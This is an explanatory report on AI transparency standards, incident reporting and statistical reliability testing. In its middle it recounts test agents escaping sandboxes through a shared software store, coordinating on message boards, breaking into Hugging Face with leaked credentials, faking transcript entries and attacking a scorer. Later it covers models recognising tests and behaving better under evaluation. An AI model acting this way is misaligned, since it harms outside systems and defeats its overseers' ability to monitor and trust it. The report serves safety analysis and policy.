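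Accidents can also arise from interactions between systems, but IEEE 7001 excludes the transparency of one system to another, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Every trading program in a market could therefore score well under the standard even if none could predict what the others were about to do.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

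Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

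The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require logs to record a system's reasons, so it comes closer to level 2 on the investigators' scale than to level 4. It covers a frontier model only when the model is part of a high-risk system. Six months of logs may also be too little to reveal a slow drift into unsafe practice.

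ISO and IEC have addressed the technical detail in ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that reached full draft in 2025. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cars had a logging standard but robots in general did not, a gap that a common format would fill.

### How much developers adopt and disclose

There is little sign that makers use IEEE 7001. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for it, but this is weak evidence because the catalogue relies on people to submit them. Winfield and colleagues said that one sign of success would be the development of more specific standards, for example for vehicles or healthcare. In late 2025, IEEE listed no active projects for the IEEE 7001 working group. IEEE also runs a separate certification programme, CertifAIEd, whose transparency criteria (IEEE, 2022) have up to three levels of detail. A CertifAIEd certificate is not a score on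 the IEEE 7001 scales.

Independent indexes show more clearly what AI developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice rather than a technical necessity, and that a binding standard could change that choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

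Both indexes measure what companies say about their products. A company could score 95 and still be unable to explain why its model took a particular action.

### Whether a learned model can reach the upper levels

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues described the users' levels 3 and 4 as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Chatbots now answer "why?" and "what if?" questions. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its recommendations. They expected it to do relatively poorly, but it did quite well. However, they found no information on what, if anything, ensured that its explanations matched its actual reasons, so they concluded that nobody could rely on the explanations.

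A learned model can therefore provide the functions that levels 3 and 4 describe even if it is unclear whether its answers are honest. Winikoff and colleagues propose a separate scoresheet for assessing how reliable a system's explanations are and what makes them reliable. They also suggest a way to detect false explanations. An assessor finds two situations in which the system behaves differently. An explanation that mentions only features the two situations share cannot account for the difference.

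So far, only the scoresheet's inventors have used it. They applied it to six systems, and some did well. A simulation of search-and-rescue drones built its explanations directly from logs of the drones' goals and plans, so users could rely on the explanations. A taxi system had a planner whose choices its developers could explain, but also a deep-learning module that produced no explanations.

Level 4 for investigators, which requires a log of reasons, raises the same difficulty. A developer could claim this level by storing an AI agent's chain of thought, but the written reasoning may leave out what drove the action. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) uses a similar scale, whose top level is a system that can explain all its behaviour, past, future and hypothetical, to everyone concerned. According to the review, the current version of the most ambitious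 project it covers falls well short of the project's goal.

High scores for other groups are easier to get. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) separates the visibility of human decisions about a system from the visibility of what goes on inside it. Much of what lawyers receive under IEEE 7001 is about human decisions. In the nextVac example, the company gets level 4 for lawyers by keeping complete audit trails, and the developer of an entirely opaque model could do the same. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing learned systems is still worthwhile because it exposes the gaps. They are right as long as readers see all five scores rather than an average.

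### When disclosure is complete and still useless

A detailed explanation can still leave people unsure how a system works. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) tested a program that rated the emotion in a piece of writing. One participant saw how much each word had contributed to the rating but still had questions about how the program worked. The paper recommends a brief explanation first, with more detail whenever the user asks for it. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), participants likewise preferred a short summary before they adopted a product and finer detail afterwards. These findings concern what people want, which may differ from what would help them make safer decisions.

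IEEE 7001 meets the objection in principle, since its definition requires information in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. But an assessor can confirm that a manual exists without checking whether anyone understood it. A stricter test would give users the manual, describe ten new situations and ask them to predict what the robot will do. Investigators mainly need an uninterpreted record. The working group debated whether a log should come with an explanation at all, because an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce errors. The safest course is to keep the raw record and store any explanation alongside it.

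Explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which data scientists became overconfident in a model after receiving tools for interpreting it. If operators of a dangerous system reacted the same way, a standard that required more explanations could make them slower to intervene.

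## Reporting accidents and near misses in a common form

A company's logs can help it avoid repeating an accident, but other companies learn nothing from them unless someone shares the lessons. Common reporting systems do this in five steps. Companies first agree on what counts as an accident or a near miss, so that they describe the same kind of event in the same way. People who see one report it, because the law requires them to or because they benefit from doing so. Analysts pool the reports and look for recurring causes. A body with authority turns the findings into a rule. Finally, the whole industry adopts the fix.

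The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows what can happen without such a system. On 1 December 1974, the plane was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. After the crash, US regulators required pilots to hold their last assigned altitude until they reached a charted part of the approach. They could have written that rule six weeks earlier if United's report had reached them.

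### What near misses can and cannot reveal

Counting near misses could cut the records needed to judge a standard from centuries to about a decade. In the earlier invented example, a disaster happens once in 50 years and a standard halves that rate. If 300 near misses occurred for every disaster, there would be six a year without the standard. That ratio is borrowed from the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich, who estimated in 1931 that 300 harmless accidents occurred for each major injury. Ten years would then bring about 60 near misses without the standard and about 30 with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

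Fewer near misses can show that a standard reduces the risk of disaster only if near misses and disasters share causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A review panel found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But the causes of slips and falls have little to do with what makes a tower of flammable liquid overflow. The stack that released the vapour in 2005 had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and those releases were a more relevant warning. A reporting standard therefore has to define near misses by the disasters they could have led to.

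Incident reporting for AI also misses any misconduct that a model successfully hides, so the near misses people know about will come mostly from models that are bad at hiding it.

### How aviation does it

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), has set common rules for investigating aircraft accidents since 1951. It defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. The country where the accident happens must investigate it through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so witnesses have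 less reason to keep quiet.

The best-known system for reporting near misses is the one NASA has run since 1976 for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA cannot suspend licences, and it removes the reporter's name. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports. It warns that they cannot be used to calculate how often something happens, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

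Flying has become far safer over this period. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, found that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a 39-fold drop in risk.

Nobody knows how much of that fall is due to reporting. Jet engines, simulators, better radar and cockpit alarms that warn of rising ground all spread in the same decades, and the accident rate of jet airliners was already falling steeply in the 1960s, before NASA's system existed. But regulators required some of these improvements because investigators had shown the need for them, so their effect is partly due to investigation. The closest thing to an estimate is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. A joint team of US regulators and airlines studied accident and incident data, chose the most promising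 fixes, and reported that the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83 per cent in the decade after 1998.

Even a mature reporting system can fail to turn evidence of a hazard into a rule. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close there more than 15,000 times since October 2021, including 85 times when they came very close. The FAA had the data but restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

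### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. But all the agents could fetch software from the same internal store, and they got out of their sandboxes through it.

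The first signs had appeared two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

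A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at that time.

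Within about a day, agents used another flaw to get back on the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and shared them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure.

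OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert that agents were attacking its own systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. It told the public on 21 July and gave its full account 46 days after the attack began.

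OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been told to exploit a software flaw that could not be exploited. They looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how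 the scorer worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The investigators also found that agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while another ran. Crash investigators don't have this problem, because an aircraft doesn't alter the data in its flight recorder. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained fakes. The ones found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators might have missed more thorough forgeries.

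The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the other model, which had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI set the dates under review, which left out the warnings in May, and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators write that they disclosed every important redaction. They took no fee, but they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they admit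 that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

The public knows in detail what the agents did but much less about why the models were disposed to do it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to check whether the developer's remedies address that cause, work that could take weeks or months. Under Annex 13, investigators determine the cause of an accident without asking the airline's permission.

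### The Medicare portal and other slow disclosures

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, lists several delays longer than 46 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, which affected organisations including the government agency Services Australia, through its portal for Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

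Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that learns of a break-in after 84 days has less than a week to save the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, which would be long enough in all of these cases, but the duty falls on the providers and users of those systems, not on the victims of an agent's break-in.

The executive counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half reached an outside party. His firm sells protection against such incidents, so his estimate deserves some caution, but the disclosed cases alone make pooled analysis worthwhile.

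### The US practices of October 2026

Before the summer, developers had no standard category for these events. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both wrote in filings to the US government that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions cover attacks on a computer system, not harm caused by the AI system itself.

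On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published a definition that does fit. It is part of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits the operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. A near miss, as the National Law Review explains, is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

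These definitions would have covered early events in the Hugging Face case. The agents' seizure of the software store in June was a control incident, even though it had harmed nobody outside OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried and failed to get around the internet block, which looks like a near miss. If OpenAI had reported both events, and other developers had reported similar ones, analysts might have seen the pattern before July.

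A control incident must be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into sending money to a thief, the agencies count the agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. This makes sense for research into why agents depart from their orders, but the definition is hard to apply in reporting because a company may have to classify an event weeks before investigators know whether an attacker was involved.

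The practices cover five stages, which the National Law Review sets out:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, rehearse the response, and have independent auditors check the controls.
- **Detect:** watch the agents' reasoning and actions, and keep the monitors and logs out of their reach.
- **Respond:** shut down the affected agents, and preserve the model, its environment and the logs.
- **Recover:** restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
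- **Report:** tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Several of these address specific failures from the summer. Investigators should have people verify key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Wijk and colleagues would then not have had to rely on a model that took part in the attack. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run resumes, so whoever is on call would no longer make that decision.

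At the reporting stage, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It should also voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, focusing on what the agents did without permission and why. The public should hear "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

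These practices cover definitions and evidence well but leave the later steps largely open. NIST is still working on common formats. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop asked for such formats and for consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also said that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

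### What California requires

California does require reports, but of fewer events. Under Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

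Four kinds of event count as incidents. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to elicit deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

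Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents did fake parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that a few small forgeries aimed at a test scorer did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether the law requires a developer to report the most serious AI control incident made public so far, and the law does not cover most near misses. That is a serious weakness if the purpose of reporting is to learn before a disaster happens.

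*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the purpose of California's SB 53 as gathering evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do so, and public bodies check the claims. Among other things, California still has to decide how to sort the incident reports, and the researchers want it to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If nobody compares the reports, they will be no more useful than the helicopter data in Washington.

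### Liability, secrecy and the lack of a power to compel

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it. The National Law Review expects courts to treat the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, voluntary or not, and notes that the practices don't address legal privilege. It advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect their findings from disclosure. That is sound legal advice, but if every company follows it, few findings will be shared. US aviation law deals with part of this problem by barring the use of the accident board's conclusions in suits for damages.

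AI developers will be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, since there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But a report about a thousand agents attacking a test scorer could come from only a few companies, and their rivals would probably guess which. Developers also guard technical details. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and withheld some figures as intellectual property.

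Different reporting rules make reports hard to combine. California allows 15 days to report an incident, New York will allow 72 hours under a law that takes effect in January 2027, and a bill in the US Senate would set a 72-hour deadline for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Developers can manage several deadlines, but analysts have a bigger problem if definitions differ too. An event that counts in one place is then missing from another's records, and analysts cannot tell whether a low count means few incidents or a narrow definition.

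The largest gap is that no US body can make an AI developer open its systems after an accident, as the US accident board can with an airline, or make the developer's competitors adopt the fix. Part of the Hugging Face case shows how the whole process could work. When OpenAI found that its agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in the software store, it reported the flaws to JFrog, and the two companies tested the repairs together. At least one of the flaws received a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track weaknesses, so other users of the software can check whether they are exposed. No such catalogue exists for the flaws in the models, and OpenAI's changes to its own training do not correct a competitor's agents that have learned the same behaviour.

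## Shared tests and numerical limits on failure

Incident reports show how systems have already failed. A standard can also work in advance, by setting a maximum failure rate and requiring evidence that a system stays below it before anyone depends on it. Engineers have set such limits for industrial controls, aircraft and railways for decades. The stricter the limit, the harder it is to show that a system meets it, and testing alone cannot provide that evidence for the rarest failures.

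### How IEC 61508 sets a limit

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable controls that perform safety functions, such as stopping a metal press when a worker's hand comes near. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if the function can no longer protect anyone, and safe if, for example, it only makes the press stop unnecessarily.

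The standard sets these limits for functions that work continuously or very often:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one unit at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 years |

(A separate scale covers functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. It limits the chance of failure each time the function is called on.)

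The level depends on how much harm a failure would do. In an invented example, a factory accepts at most one death in 100 million hours of running a machine, and one in ten failures of the machine's guard would kill someone. The guard may then fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours, so it needs SIL 3.

Very strict limits on failure make sense for a fleet, even if they can look excessive for a single machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known example, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for critical systems on airliners. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system exactly at that limit would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini quote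 left software faults out of the calculation. They object that it is unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical limit when everything else has to meet one.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

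(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were 3/n, testers would expect three failures and would see none only about one time in 20. The rule also works with hours in place of trials.

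The result is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, since a system with no recorded failures may be perfect. It is also the smallest bound that a test of n trials can produce. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need over 50% more trials to support the same limit.

The rule requires about 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets the airliner limit of one failure per billion hours. One unit would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand units running at once would take about 340 years.

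In the second case, an AI model passes 1,000 test runs without a failure, but it may still fail in up to 0.3 per cent of runs. If customers run it a million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. To support a limit of one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean runs, which is affordable for short text exchanges. But to show that a disaster happens no more than once a century at the same rate of use, the developer would need about 110 billion clean runs, and somebody would have to check every one.

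### Why longer tests do not close the gap

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered an even stricter limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing a single unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

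Engineers repair each fault as it appears during testing, so the program improves, and a statistical model can project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

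Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault that takes longer to find, and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which testers found and fixed 130 faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

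A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the hours a program ran before the repair are good evidence about the repaired program only if the repair did no harm. Showing that takes another long test. AI developers face this problem when they retrain a model to fix its behaviour. Retraining can change numbers throughout the model, so a clean record for the previous version is weak evidence about the new one.

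Littlewood and Strigini also treat probability as a degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a billion hours, she must watch for a billion hours. A much shorter test is enough only if she already had strong reasons to trust the program, and most of her confidence then comes from those reasons.

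A developer's record is one possible reason to trust its next system. But if a method has produced n safe systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases in a row, the chance that the next one is unsafe is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. This estimate assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, but successive frontier models are designed to differ in their abilities.

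Software can still be extremely reliable. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for such a record comes from running many copies for a long time, so the public bears the risk before the evidence is available.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The standard therefore also relies on rules for how engineers develop the software.

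Fast testing can, however, show that a system meets strict failure limits if the system rarely has to decide anything. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 16 days. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so they gain nothing from this approach. An AI system that decides once a month whether to shut down a plant might gain a great deal, provided that testers could invent millions of realistic emergencies and knew the right answer to each.

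### The same problem on the road

Driverless cars are the nearest large-scale example of an opaque autonomous system with a known benchmark, because human drivers have an accident rate. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND, calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do as well:

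| What the test should show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent better than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first figure for deaths again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. The target death rate also falls as human drivers and their cars improve. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

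Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove cars are safe by test-driving them before sale. That conclusion has held up well. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, but largely while carrying passengers. That distance was enough to compare injuries, but not yet deaths. Regulators got their evidence by letting a limited service grow and watching it, which is reasonable when the worst single failure is a car crash but a poor way to learn about a failure that could disable a power grid.

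### Why a clean record means less for AI

These calculations give AI developers too much credit, because the statistics rest on assumptions that AI systems often break.

Test conditions have to match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability varies greatly from one user to another, and that nobody could convert a figure measured in one setting into one for another. A general-purpose model has no single setting, because people use it for homework and for running servers, and they invent new uses after testing ends. Some users are attackers. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million looks safe in a random test, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it.

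Trials also have to be independent. A developer that runs 100 scenarios ten times each has 1,000 runs, but if failure depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test contains only about 100 independent trials. A record with no failures then supports an upper limit of 3 per cent on the failure rate, instead of 0.3 per cent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends both repeated trials and varied test items in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Repeating a question measures how much a model's answers to it vary, but varied questions are needed to test how the model copes with different situations.

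Failures in use are not independent either, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean 3,000 every day, or none for nearly a year and then a million in a single day, when a news event or a change in a common tool triggers the same fault everywhere. Both patterns satisfy the same numerical limit, but a hospital or a bank could cope with the first much more easily.

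### Systems that recognise a test

The most damaging assumption for AI is that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with software that detected when its diesel cars were on a laboratory test stand, using signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

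The laboratory test was a shared, precise and legally binding standard, but its precision made cheating easier because a fixed driving cycle is easy to recognise. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU later added road tests to its approval procedure.

An AI model can develop a similar habit without anyone intending it, leaving no cheating routine for an inspector to find. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not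 that they do so unprompted or act on it.

Other experiments tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to conclude that the situation was a test, and more common when they altered it to conclude that it was not. An unknown part of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests. Anthropic obtained a similar result that year when it suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some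 tests.

By early 2026, the problem was interfering with outside assessments. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

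Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 800 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200 runs are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the rule of three's upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can bound that rate. Testers do not know which runs to discard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to report any awareness that a model expresses, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing so, and that measuring this unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem.

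Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also sample the model's behaviour after release, much like testing a car on the road. Sampling works when failures happen often enough to appear in the sample and the harm they cause is survivable.

### What common AI tests have achieved

AI has nothing like the SIL table yet. Standards bodies and governments are still working on a preliminary step, which is to get different testers to test in the same way.

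In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes as the first international standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which scores a model against fixed criteria, and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. According to the proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, current methods are fragmented and developers want common ones. ISO lists the standard as under development, with a working-group draft.

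The planned standard will deliberately leave out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes it easier to agree on and to apply to many products, but two laboratories could follow it and produce very different evidence. If one tries 100 independent prompts and the other 100,000, and neither sees a failure, the first test supports an upper limit of 3 per cent on the failure rate and the second a limit of 0.003 per cent. The standard also covers only systems that take in text and return text, which leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous.

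The institutes' guidance of July 2026 is more detailed. It comes from a network of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. Its most useful advice is about how testers can avoid misleading themselves. They should try out prompts and settings on some of the test questions and calculate the final score on questions they have set aside, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total. They should score every model by the same criteria but need not give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. When a language model does the marking, people should check a sample of its marks.

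Holding questions back leaves only 100 to 150 of a 500-question benchmark for the final score. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on those questions supports an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 2 to 3 per cent. That is adequate for comparing the capabilities of two models, which is the guidance's main purpose.

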